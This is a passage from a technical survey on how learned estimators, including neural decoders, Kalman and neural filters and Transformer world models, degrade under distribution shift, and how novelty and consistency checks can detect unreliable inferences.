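A decoder can be recalibrated from the user's own output, without labelled trials or a pause in use. After each sentence, a language model corrects the decoder's output, and the decoder trains on the corrected sentence as if it were correct. If the decoder produces "I want some wader" and the language model changes the last word to "water", then "water" becomes the label for the brain activity behind that word. In 2023, Fan and colleagues reported using this kind of recalibration for brain-to-text communication over one year.

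Recalibration can fail badly if it starts from a poor decoder, because the language model then supplies wrong sentences and the decoder learns from them. When Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues began recalibrating a standard decoder only at the first test session, its word error rate was 55.7% in that session and above 90% from the next one onwards. When they started from ALIGN instead, the error rate stayed between 29% and 33%.

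For the second participant, who had only five labelled training sessions, ALIGN slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Between 71 and 86 days after the last labelled session, its word error rate rose from 45.4% to 71.8% even with recalibration, while that of a standard recurrent decoder rose from 51.3% to 99.1%. Recalibration probably works best when the system is used often enough for each change to be small.

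### Pretraining on many brains

Neurons in one brain have no direct counterparts in another, so a decoder cannot simply reuse its weights for individual neurons on a new subject. Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, describe POSSM, a decoder that gives each neuron its own learned code and shares the rest of its network across subjects. They pretrained it on recordings of 24,504 neural units from 140 sessions of monkeys reaching for targets.

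Adapting POSSM to a new session meant either learning codes only for the new neurons and session, which usually updates less than 1% of the parameters, or learning those codes first and then adjusting the whole network. The table compares both options with training a new network on the test session alone. It shows mean R² for the version of POSSM built on a standard recurrent network.

| Test recordings | New network | Pretrained, new codes only | Pretrained, all adjusted |
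|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar monkey, new days (2016) | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| New monkey, reaches from the centre | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.902 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| Monkey from a new dataset | 0.816 | 0.794 | 0.865 |

These scores are much higher than TCLA's between monkeys, but all three options used recorded movements from the new session as labels. With those labels, pretraining added at most 0.05, and that gain comes from a single session. On every new monkey, learning only the new codes did slightly worse than starting from scratch. Pretraining on monkeys also improved the decoding of a person's imagined handwriting, so some of what the network learns transfers between species, but it still needs labelled data from the new user.

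### A fixed decoder that lasted for months

Not every decoder needs regular recalibration. In 2023, Hosman and colleagues reported that a fixed recurrent decoder gave people high-performance cursor control for months. The recurrent network that had negative FALCON scores without new data had trained on a single session, which may explain why it did worse. Le and colleagues cite the cursor decoder as an example of training on many sessions so that the network learns to cope with the variation between them. This approach requires months of labelled data, so the calibration work still has to be done, but at the start. If later changes resemble those seen in training, the decoder is mostly interpolating.

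Cursor control is also easier because the user can see errors and correct them. Suppose the decoder rotates every movement by an angle θ, and the user keeps aiming at the target from wherever the cursor is. The cursor then approaches the target at cos θ times its speed, so its path is 1/cos θ times as long as a straight path. A 30-degree error lengthens the path by only 15%. With a 60-degree error, R² on recorded data would be 0, but the cursor would still reach the target after travelling twice the distance. With an error above 90 degrees, the cursor would move away from the target.

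Tests on recorded data leave out this kind of correction and any change that feedback causes in the neural activity itself. Le and colleagues note that SPINT has not yet been tested under such changes in live use. Users have less room to correct decoded speech, because a wrong phoneme is already part of the sentence when they see it.

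## Does tracking a state over time survive changed dynamics?

A tracking filter corrects its estimate of the hidden state by predicting each observation and comparing the prediction with the real one. To make the prediction, it needs a model of how the state moves. If the motion changes after training (a dynamics shift), this model can be wrong even though the sensor works as before.

### Predicting and correcting

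The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, assumes that

zₜ = F zₜ₋₁ + wₜ

xₜ = H zₜ + vₜ

The matrix F describes the motion, and H describes the observation process. The noise terms wₜ and vₜ have mean zero and covariances Q and R. At every step, the filter has an estimate ẑ of the state and a covariance P for its uncertainty. The predict step moves both forward in time:

ẑₜ⁻ = F ẑₜ₋₁

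Pₜ⁻ = F Pₜ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

The innovation is the difference between the new observation and the predicted one:

eₜ = xₜ − H ẑₜ⁻

The update step adds part of the innovation to the prediction, and the gain K determines how much:

Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ (H Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

ẑₜ = ẑₜ⁻ + Kₜ eₜ

Pₜ = (I − Kₜ H) Pₜ⁻

The update applies Bayes' theorem with the prediction as the prior. If the model is correct and all the noise is normally distributed and independent over time, ẑₜ is the posterior mean given every observation so far.

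Suppose an object drifts at random along a line, with a variance of 0.05 square metres per step, and a sensor measures its position with noise variance 1. The filter's gain settles at 0.2 and its stated variance also settles at 0.2. Now the object starts moving steadily at 1 metre per step, while the filter still assumes random drift. Each prediction falls another metre behind, and each update removes a fifth of the gap. If b is the average lag after an update, then

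bₜ = 0.8(bₜ₋₁ + 1)

The lag is 0.8 metres after one step, 1.44 after two and 1.95 after three, and it approaches 4 metres. With the sensor switched off, the lag would keep growing by a metre per step. Observations limit the error from a wrong motion model but don't remove it.

The stated variance stays at 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, because the equations for P and K do not use the readings. But the innovations now average 5 metres instead of 0. A later section describes a statistical test for such changes.

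One very precise observation can remove most of the lag. If a second sensor gives a single reading with noise variance 0.01, the gain is 0.96 and the lag falls from 5 metres to 0.19 metres. But the filter's stated variance also falls, to about 0.01, so the gain for the next ordinary reading is only 0.06, and the lag is back to 1.1 metres one step later.

A permanently higher gain works better. The table shows the mean squared error for three gains, once each has settled.

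| Gain | Error with random drift only | Average lag at 1 metre per step | Error at 1 metre per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 4.00 m | 16.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 m | 1.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 m | 0.71 |

A gain of 0.75 is close to the best for the moving object. To obtain it, an engineer would have to set Q to 2.25, 45 times the true variance of the drift. Adding the object's velocity to the hidden state would be better, since it would remove the lag altogether. However, a filter that assumes constant velocity will lag in the same way when the object accelerates.

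### Learning the noise settings

Learned filters differ in how much of this procedure they replace. The smallest change is to learn only Q and R.

Engineers usually estimate these settings from measured noise. If they have recordings with known states, they set Q to the covariance of zₜ − F zₜ₋₁. For the moving object, this still gives 0.05, because the steady motion changes the mean of these differences but not their covariance. The filter's error is therefore 16.2 even though the noise estimate is exactly right.

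Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, proposed the Optimized Kalman Filter (OKF), which keeps the standard equations but chooses Q and R by gradient descent on the error in the estimated states. They arrived at it by accident after building a neural filter, based on a recurrent network called an LSTM, to track targets with a Doppler radar. Such a radar measures a target's location and its speed towards or away from the radar. The neural filter was more accurate than a standard Kalman filter, but they then noticed that they had trained the network to reduce its errors and had set the Kalman filter's Q and R from noise estimates.

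Greenberg and colleagues trained a neural filter and OKF, a Kalman filter whose parameters are also trained on the tracking error, on simulated targets with a limited range of accelerations. They then tested both on lower and higher accelerations too. The neural filter beat the standard Kalman filter, but OKF beat both, including at the accelerations absent from training. The network's whole advantage over the standard filter had come from training its parameters on the tracking error. They tested only one neural filter and a few variants of it, so the result does not show that neural filters are useless. But they also found ten earlier studies that compared a trained network with a Kalman filter that had not been trained in the same way, which makes the networks' reported advantages hard to interpret.

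OKF's improvement over the standard filter varied widely. It reduced the mean squared error only from 125.9 to 118.8 for freely turning targets, but from 151.7 to 84.2 in a simplified radar problem. The filter in the radar problem has to convert a speed along the radar's line of sight into a three-dimensional velocity using only an approximate line of sight, which adds an error that grows with the target's speed. OKF learned to treat the speed measurement as less reliable, whereas ordinary noise estimation counted only the radar's own noise.

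To test transfer, Greenberg and colleagues trained on each of five radar scenarios, from the simplified problem to free turning, and tested on all five. OKF was more accurate than the standard filter for most pairs of training and test scenarios, sometimes by a large margin, and was only slightly less accurate for the few others. But they reported the ratio of the two filters' errors, so OKF could score well even if both filters became much worse in the new scenario.

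The moving object shows why learned settings may transfer well in one direction and badly in another. If its speed doubles to 2 metres per step, the filter with a gain of 0.75 has an error of 1.05, while the one with a gain of 0.2 has an error of 64.2. A high gain makes the estimate depend less on the motion model, so changes in the motion increase the error less. But if the object stops and only drifts, the error is 0.60 with the high gain, three times the 0.20 with the low gain. The learned Q reflects the training speeds, much as an ordinary network reflects the prior in its training data.

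### Learning the gain or the whole estimator

KalmanNet (2022) uses recurrent networks to compute the gain instead of the standard formula, but keeps known functions for the motion and the observation process, according to *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026). The gain can then depend on recent observations, which the standard equations do not allow. In principle, such a network could raise the gain when the innovations grow, but it has to learn this from its training sequences. If those never contain a change in motion, the network has no example to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues count KalmanNet's original study among the ten with an untrained baseline.

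A model-free estimator learns to map the sequence of observations directly to the state. *Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compared six neural networks of this kind with four classical filters on five nonlinear systems. The classical filters received the correct equations and noise levels. The networks had about 100,000 parameters each and learned only from example sequences of 100 steps. The test sequences had 500 steps, or 200 for the quadrotor (a four-rotor drone, simulated as moving only in a vertical plane).

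The table shows the median root mean squared error of the best method of each kind, excluding sequences with extreme errors. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) replaces a nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter (UKF) passes a few carefully chosen points through the nonlinear model instead.

| System | Best classical filter | Its error | Best network | Its error |
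|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object re-entering the atmosphere | UKF | 0.626 | Mamba-2 | 0.631 |
| Target seen only by its direction | UKF | 180.9 | Mamba | 168.1 |
| Lorenz 96, a chaotic system | UKF | 0.048 | Mamba and Mamba-2 | 0.052 |
| Linked pendulums | EKF | 0.080 | Mamba-2 | 0.092 |
| Quadrotor | EKF | 0.287 | Mamba-2 | 5.702 |

Like a filter, Mamba and Mamba-2 maintain an internal state and update it with each observation. They came close to the best classical filter on four systems, but on the quadrotor the EKF's error was about 20 times smaller than theirs. Even with the correct equations, the EKF had an error of 5.289 on the re-entering object, more than eight times that of Mamba-2, presumably because a linear approximation fits that motion poorly.

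This comparison changes only the length of the sequences, so it doesn't measure accuracy under unfamiliar dynamics. When the dynamics change, explicit equations have a practical advantage. If the quadrotor picks up a parcel, an engineer can enter the new mass in the EKF, while a network trained on the old mass needs new training data. But if nobody notices the parcel, the EKF will also use the wrong mass. Liu and colleagues also left out methods such as KalmanNet, which combine known equations with learned parts.

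### Inferring the dynamics from context

A network might not need retraining if it learned to filter many different systems and received a description of the current one as input. Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained Transformers this way in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*. Each training example came from a new random linear system with eight hidden dimensions. The input contained F, Q and R, followed by up to 40 observations, each with its measurement vector (the row of H for that step). In most experiments, the network predicted the next observation. In one, it estimated the hidden state, and its error approached the Kalman filter's as the number of observations grew.

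The researchers then changed the systems without retraining the network. In one test, they drew the entries of the measurement vectors uniformly between 0 and 3 instead of from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This raised the average squared length of a vector from 8 to 24, a value that fewer than 1 in 400 training vectors exceeded. In another test, they generated the matrix F by a different method. In both tests, the network's predictions stayed close to the Kalman filter's.

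However, the network received the new F and the new measurement vectors as part of its input, so it was told how the dynamics had changed. A Kalman filter given the same matrices would adapt too. The second test also replaced systems that could be unstable with systems guaranteed to be stable, on which Akram and Vikalo had found smaller differences between methods. Going from stable systems to potentially unstable ones would have been a harder test.

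Their experiments with missing information are closer to a real dynamics shift. Leaving out Q and R made little difference. When the researchers also left out F, the network did about as well in eight dimensions as simple regression by gradient descent, which assumes that the state never changes. With only two hidden dimensions, it came close to a Kalman filter that had all the matrices. This difference makes sense because an unknown F has 64 entries in eight dimensions but only 4 in two, and the network had at most 40 single-number observations to infer them from. When the measurement vectors were also missing, errors in the eight-dimensional systems increased sharply.

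A network can therefore infer new dynamics from context if there are few unknown quantities and enough observations. But this takes time, and if a system changes abruptly, the network has no observations of the new dynamics until after the change.

### A drone that failed to land

Researchers can also learn only the motion model and leave the rest of the filter to physics and geometry. *Variational State-Space Models for Localisation and Dense 3D Mapping in 6 DoF* (Mirchev, Kayalibay and colleagues, 2020) tests this on recordings of real drone flights. The system infers a drone's pose from images with depth while building a map of the surroundings. Its motion model predicts the next pose from the drone's acceleration and rotation sensors. The paper compares an engineered motion model, which adds up the sensor readings according to the laws of motion, with a learned one, in which a network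 corrects the engineered predictions.

When the models had to predict 100 steps ahead without images, the learned model's position error was 1.16 metres and the engineered model's was 13.77 metres. The learned model probably did better because it had learned to correct biases in the sensors. The test flights followed shapes that were absent from its training flights, so the learned model had not simply memorised the routes.

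With images available, the two models performed about equally well on six of the eight test flights. On the other two, the learned model's average errors were 0.37 and 0.63 metres, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for the engineered model. In both cases, the learned model had almost no problems until the drone landed badly or fell over. The motion sensors then gave readings outside the network's training range, and the position estimate failed during the last two seconds.

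This failure lasted two seconds, so an average over the whole flight partly hides it, but it happened when the drone was closest to the ground. Mirchev and colleagues do not explain why the images failed to correct the position. The network, which also outputs the uncertainty of its predictions, may have given a wrong prediction with too little uncertainty. The images would then have had too little influence, as the ordinary readings did after the very accurate one in the earlier example.

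### Can a model predict well without tracking the state?

The filters above mostly learn from known states, whereas many sequence models learn only to predict the next item in a sequence. Accurate predictions might suggest that these models have also learned to track the hidden state that produces the sequence.

Vafa and colleagues tested this idea on Manhattan taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained Transformers on sequences of an origin, a destination and the turns between them. The hidden state is the intersection the taxi has reached. The sequences contain no landmarks, so a model can work out the position only from the origin and the turns, like a filter that predicts but never receives a correcting observation.

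The most accurate model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it tracked its position correctly. If every intersection allowed all four directions, a model could make only legal turns without tracking its position at all. Manhattan restricts more turns than that, but many of its intersections still allow the same ones. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's routes looked very different from the real one.

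They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn. The streets stayed the same, but the taxi's position evolved differently than in the training routes. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
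| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Without detours, the three models look almost equally good. When detours occur at 1% of turns, a ride of 32 turns has a 72% chance of having none. If the test rides were about that long, the model trained on shortest paths failed on most rides with at least one detour. Random walks include wandering, so detours are less unusual for the model trained on them. Even that model's score fell to 51% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of its choices with the legal turn it rated least likely. They concluded that the models had learned an incoherent map of the city.

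Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that conclusion for the random-walk model. An illegal turn could come from a wrong map or from a wrong position on a correct map. They therefore looked for the taxi's position in the model's internal activations, and could identify it with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the model's code for one intersection and then supplied a turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. Changing the encoded position also changed the model's next turn to match, so the model was using this information.

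They attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position. The codes for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the network's internal space and overlap. On long rides, the signal for the true position can become so weak that noise activates the code for another intersection. The worst errors occurred after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the data in the map-reconstruction test. Removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

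Individual forced turns did no more damage to the internal position than other turns. The detours caused errors mainly because they kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time and produced very unusual routes.

Some position errors had no visible effect. The model gives similar codes to intersections that allow the same turns, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The model can then recover its position from its record of recent positions. This makes the routes more reliable, but the rate of legal turns therefore overstates how well the model tracks its position.

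Other tests of the same model compare pairs of routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes one from the taxi study. If a continuation is legal after only one of two routes, the model should give it a probability above 1% after that route and below 1% after the other. A related test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and checks whether the same continuations remain likely after both. The model failed this test in 94 of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, although its activations encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair. The continuations had taken the model into unfamiliar situations.

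This is good evidence that the random-walk model had learned the map, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the models trained on shortest paths, which failed with far fewer detours. Their results also depend on test design and architecture. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested only pairs of places that required no longer-range planning than the training routes, so that errors would be more likely to reflect the map. It also found that adding layers to the Transformer improved its results substantially, while making the layers wider hardly helped.

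A predictor can also be accurate without representing the cause of the motion. For a planet on a circular orbit around the origin, successive positions p satisfy

pₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(θ) pₜ − pₜ₋₁

where θ is the angle the planet covers in each step. A model can estimate θ from earlier positions and predict the orbit perfectly without representing mass or gravity. The rule would fail if a second planet passed close by, whereas Newton's laws would still apply.

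In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on orbital trajectories, then adapted it to new tasks with a small amount of data and examined how it extrapolated. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have extrapolated towards the correct forces. It predicted orbits well but did not apply Newtonian mechanics to the new tasks. This failure may not mean that the model lacked the correct information, since the taxi result suggests that a model can contain such information without using it reliably in an unfamiliar task. Even so, a model that cannot use its information about forces will be of little help when the forces change.

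## Can the observations show that an inference is unreliable?

When an estimator is in use, nobody knows the true state, so users have to look for signs of error in the observations. They can check how unusual an observation is compared with the training data (a novelty check) or how well the inferred state accounts for it (a consistency check). Neither check needs labels. These checks detect many failures, but they miss some serious changes that don't show up in the observations, and they sometimes flag harmless ones.

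### Measuring novelty

The Gaussian sensor from earlier sections has training readings with mean 0 and variance 1.25. A simple novelty score for a reading x is x²/1.25. For a list of numbers s with training mean m and covariance C, the equivalent is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

If s is normally distributed in training, this score follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the alarm threshold. When s is a single number, 5% of training cases score above 3.84, so the check flags readings beyond ±2.19.

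Photographs and epidemic curves contain too many numbers, with too irregular a distribution, for this to work directly. Schmitt and colleagues therefore check the summaries that a posterior network already computes from each observation. Their detector has four steps:

1. Train the summary network h and the posterior network q on simulations, with a penalty that pushes the summaries towards a standard normal distribution: E[−log q(z|h(x))] + γ · MMD²(h(x), N(0, I)).
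2. Simulate a large set of new observations and store their summaries.
3. Pass N real observations through h, and measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between their summaries and the stored ones.
4. Repeat step 3 many times with N simulated observations in place of the real ones. The value that only 5% of these repetitions exceed is the alarm threshold.

For two distributions P and Q, the MMD is defined by

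MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. If P and Q are the same, the three terms cancel. With this kernel, two normal distributions with variance 1 have an MMD² of 0.18 if their means differ by 1, and 0.90 if their means differ by 3. Schmitt and colleagues add up several kernels of different widths, so that the score responds to both small and large differences.

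### What the summary detector finds

In the reaction-time experiment described earlier, the detector's scores rose in the same order as the network's errors, from 0.45 for clean data to 1.18 for slow responses, 2.33 for a mixture and 2.68 for fast guesses.

Schmitt and colleagues ran a harder test with a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They trained on the full model, then simulated test data from versions with one part missing. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

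| Missing part | One time series | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| How cases are observed | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Carrier stage of the disease | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

When the researchers tested Germany's real case numbers from March and April 2020, the score was far below the threshold, and they concluded that the model was well specified. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had only one time series for Germany, and with one series the detector failed more than a third of the time to detect that the carrier stage was absent.

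The number of summaries also affects what the detector can find. Suppose the hidden state z is a mean, and the simulator draws two readings around it, each with variance 2. Their average contains all their information about z, so one summary is enough to infer it. If the real readings have variances of 1 and 3, the average has the same distribution as before, so a detector that uses only the average cannot find the change. The estimate is still as accurate as it was in training, but giving the first reading more weight would reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.75.

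A second summary would reveal this change. But extra summaries also give the posterior network more unfamiliar inputs, which is why the network with four summaries made larger errors than the one with two in the earlier Gaussian experiment. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend at least two summaries, or even four, for each inferred number.

A small change can go undetected in a very long summary. The COVID-19 network computed 192 numbers. If these were independent and normal, d² would average 192 in training and its 5% threshold would be about 225. Shifting one of them by three standard deviations would raise the average by only 9. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) explains that its method corrects a data set only after an MMD alarm, so contamination too weak to trigger the alarm goes uncorrected.

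A high novelty score does not always mean a large error. The table compares the detector's scores with the errors of the handwritten-digit network described earlier. That network trained on the digits 0 to 4, with and without the digit's identity as an input.

| Test images | Image only: score | Image only: error | With identity: score | With identity: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4, familiar styles | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
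| Digits 0–4, extreme styles | 1.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Digit 7 | 3.79 | 0.99 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| Digit 9 | 5.70 | 0.75 | 2.47 | 0.69 |

Every unfamiliar group scored higher than the familiar one, so the detector can flag unfamiliar data. But the digit 9 had a higher score than the digit 7 and a smaller error. For extreme styles, adding the digit's identity reduced the score to about a tenth while the error doubled. The size of the score is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error.

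### Checking the inferred state against the observation

A posterior predictive check draws several states from the estimated posterior, runs the simulator with each one, and compares the simulated observations with the real one. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a failed check does not show whether the inference is inaccurate or the simulator cannot produce data like the real observation. Passing the check is not enough to validate the inference.

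The result depends on which feature of the data the user compares. In the earlier example of 100 readings with unexpected noise, comparing spreads reveals the problem, but comparing averages does not, because data simulated from the exact posterior have nearly the same average as the real data.

These checks are also partly circular, because they test the inferred state against the same observation it was inferred from. For a reading x, the Gaussian sensor's estimator returns a mean of 0.8x and a variance of 0.2, so a simulated new reading has mean 0.8x and variance 0.45. The real reading falls outside the central 95% of that distribution only if it is beyond ±6.6, whereas the novelty check flags anything beyond ±2.19.

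Models with many parameters have more ways to fit data they should not be able to explain. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) applied an MMD test to predictive distributions and found that errors in the model were harder to detect when the model had many parameters to estimate. Schmitt and colleagues add that a network's posterior can be wrong under a simulation gap and still look legitimate, so any check based on that posterior tests the simulator only indirectly.

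### Testing a filter's predictions

A tracking filter avoids this circularity because it predicts each observation before receiving it. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares the innovation e with the covariance V that the filter predicted for it:

NIS = eᵀ V⁻¹ e, with V = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

If the model is correct and the noise is normally distributed, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the observation.

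The previous section's filter for a drifting object had a predicted position variance of 0.25 and a sensor noise variance of 1, so V = 1.25. An innovation of 3 metres gives 3²/1.25 = 7.2, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A correct filter would produce a value that large less than 1% of the time.

When the object starts moving at 1 metre per step, the average innovation is 1 metre on the first step and about 3 metres on the fourth. The chance of an alarm is 15% on the first step, 75% on the fourth, and 99% once the lag has settled. If the object moves at 0.3 metres per step, each reading has only a 27% chance of triggering an alarm. Summing the NIS over ten readings and comparing the total with the matching threshold of 18.3 raises the chance of an alarm to about 85%.

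Adding up readings delays the alarm, but testing every reading separately causes many false alarms. At ten readings a second, a 5% threshold produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. The test also requires realistic covariances, because a filter that overstates its uncertainty will accept large innovations as normal.

### Checking a camera pose

The usual consistency check for a camera pose is to count its inliers, the matched points that agree with it. In *Can You Trust Your Pose?*, Ferranti, Li and colleagues (2020) found an indoor example with 1,247 inliers where the estimated position was wrong by 13.6 metres. Most of the matches were on a ceiling with a repeating pattern.

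Inliers crowded into a small part of the image may come from a similar object somewhere else, such as another chair of the same model. Ferranti and colleagues therefore combined the inlier count n with c₁ and c₂, the fractions of the new photograph and the reference image that lie near an inlier:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁n + w₂c₁ + w₃c₂)))

They fitted b and the weights on candidate poses for 230 photographs and tested the score on 99 others. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. Precision is the fraction of accepted poses that are correct, and recall is the fraction of correct poses that the check accepts. With one pose per photograph, the area was 86.9% for the inlier count alone and 91.2% for the combined score. With all the candidate poses included, the areas were 69.8% and 75%.

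The score also did slightly better overall than the inlier count on outdoor scenes in Cambridge without retraining, although it did worse at the Old Hospital. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Recovering from Pose-Selection Failures in Repeated Visual Localization*, later adapted the score to choose between candidate poses and fitted it on one floor of Gangnam Station. On another floor, the adapted score raised the share of photographs located to within 5 metres and 10 degrees from 84.0% to 88.6%. At a different site, however, it corrected 15 failures but replaced 22 correct poses with wrong ones.

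Newer methods use evidence beyond inliers. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization*, use VGGT to derive a separate pose from each reference photograph. One of their reliability scores measures how far apart these poses are. Another estimates the uncertainty of the combined position from the points that VGGT tracks between images. They evaluate the scores by the probability that a failed pose scores worse than a correct one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The two scores together reached 0.82 on 7-Scenes and 0.77 on Cambridge, and the tracking score alone reached about 0.81 in Gangnam Station. Counting the references that agreed was hardly better than guessing.

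The station result covers only the photographs with enough tracked points to calculate the uncertainty, 47% on one floor and 75% on the other. The system rejects the rest, so a user would get no answer for many photographs even before the score was used.

*Agentic Relative Camera Pose Estimation via Learned Ranking and Verification* (2026) trains a model to rank and verify poses from several estimators. *OpenFLAME* (2025), a positioning system for augmented reality, renders the scene from the estimated pose and measures how similar the rendering is to the photograph. Unlike inlier counts, these similarity scores can be compared between localisation services that use different methods. However, if two corridors look the same, their renderings will too, so a pose in the wrong corridor can still score highly.

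Repeated structures in Gangnam Station often made photographs match the wrong place better than the right one. Kim and colleagues report that a standard pipeline failed to locate 420 photographs on one floor. For 210 of them, it had found a correct pose but chosen an incorrect one with more inliers.

A low estimated uncertainty can be misleading too. To compare learned models with geometry, Kim and colleagues used a gate that accepts a Cambridge pose if its estimated position uncertainty is below 5 centimetres, a fifth of the 25-centimetre tolerance. It accepted 77% of the two-reference poses, and more than a third of the accepted poses were wrong. The uncertainty describes how tightly the matched points determine the pose, assuming that the 3D points are exact.

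### Undetectable changes and false alarms

The Gaussian sensor shows that an alarm can be only weakly related to the damage. The table shows the results of applying the novelty check and the posterior predictive check to single readings. Both checks use limits that cover 95% of the expected readings.

| Change | Mean squared error | Novelty check flags | Predictive check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
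| None | 0.20 | 5% | 0% |
| Prior mean 3 | 0.56 | 77% | 0.1% |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.68 | 12% | 0% |
| Gain 2 | 0.52 | 29% | 0.1% |
| Gain −1 | 3.40 | 5% | 0% |
| Gain 1.25 and prior mean 3 | 0.16 | 88% | 2% |

A gain of −1 causes by far the largest error but, as explained earlier, leaves the distribution of readings unchanged. Any check that uses only the readings and the trained model will therefore flag a problem at the same rate as in training. More readings would eventually reveal the extra noise or the doubled gain, which both increase the variance of the readings, but would never reveal this change. The predictive check also fails, because a reading of 2 is consistent with the trained model's inferred state of 1.6, even if the true state is −2.

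The last row shows a false alarm, because 88% of the readings look unusual even though the estimates are more accurate than in training. The stronger gain cancels the estimator's pull towards 0, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Photographs could cause similar false alarms. Snow made little difference to localisation in the Oxford benchmark, so rejecting every photograph with snow would discard mostly good poses.

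Even detecting that an observation comes from a new distribution has theoretical limits. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems for classifiers that may receive inputs from classes absent from training. The proofs use probably approximately correct learning, in which a learner with enough examples must, with high probability, come close to the lowest achievable error. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) states the simplest limit, which is that no method can always tell the training and new distributions apart if their supports overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either. It also proves that detection is sometimes impossible to learn even when the supports do not overlap.

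In practice, the error rate depends on how much the two distributions overlap. When the sensor's prior mean moves to 3, the best possible rule puts the boundary at a reading of 1.5 and misclassifies 9% of the readings from each distribution. If the user can average ten readings that all come from the same unknown distribution, the error falls to about 1 in 90,000. Fang also notes that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives other conditions under which detection is learnable. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every possible change, but not one that works well for a particular kind of change.

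### Information that can expose the error

A known action can reveal the reversed sensor. Suppose a robot moves 2 metres to the right between two readings. The model predicts that the reading will rise by 2, but with a gain of −1 it falls by about 2, so the innovation is about −4. The difference between two readings has a noise variance of 0.5, so the NIS is about 16/0.5 = 32, far above 3.84. The test works only if the robot moved as commanded, because a robot with a normal sensor that was pushed 2 metres to the left would produce the same drop in the readings.

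Past positions can provide similar evidence if the camera moves smoothly. Kim and colleagues propose a method for repeated localisation that keeps the last five estimated positions and forecasts the next one several times, leaving out a different past position each time. The method uses the candidate pose with the most inliers unless another candidate is much closer (at most about 5% of the distance) to every forecast that fits the past positions well.

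Among 2,620 photographs on the station floor with many repeated structures, this corrected 97 failures and spoiled 6 correct poses. At the site where the adapted confidence score had done more harm than good, it corrected 16 and spoiled none. A Kalman filter that selected poses by their NIS corrected 66 and spoiled 5 on the station floor. The best NIS threshold on the development data was 0.72, whereas a 5% chi-square test in three dimensions would use 7.81, so the filter's assumed noise was probably far from realistic. Past positions become less useful when the camera takes photographs less often, and they could support the wrong corridor if most recent estimates were also there.

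A second sensor can reveal a fault in the first if it does not share that fault. Suppose it works as the first one did in training, with independent noise of the same size. The difference between the two readings then normally has a variance of 0.5. If the first sensor's gain becomes −1, the variance rises to 4.5, and a 5% test on the difference flags about half of all pairs, even though neither sensor's readings look unusual on their own. The test does not identify the faulty sensor, and if both gains became −1, the variance would stay at 0.5 and the test would not detect the fault.

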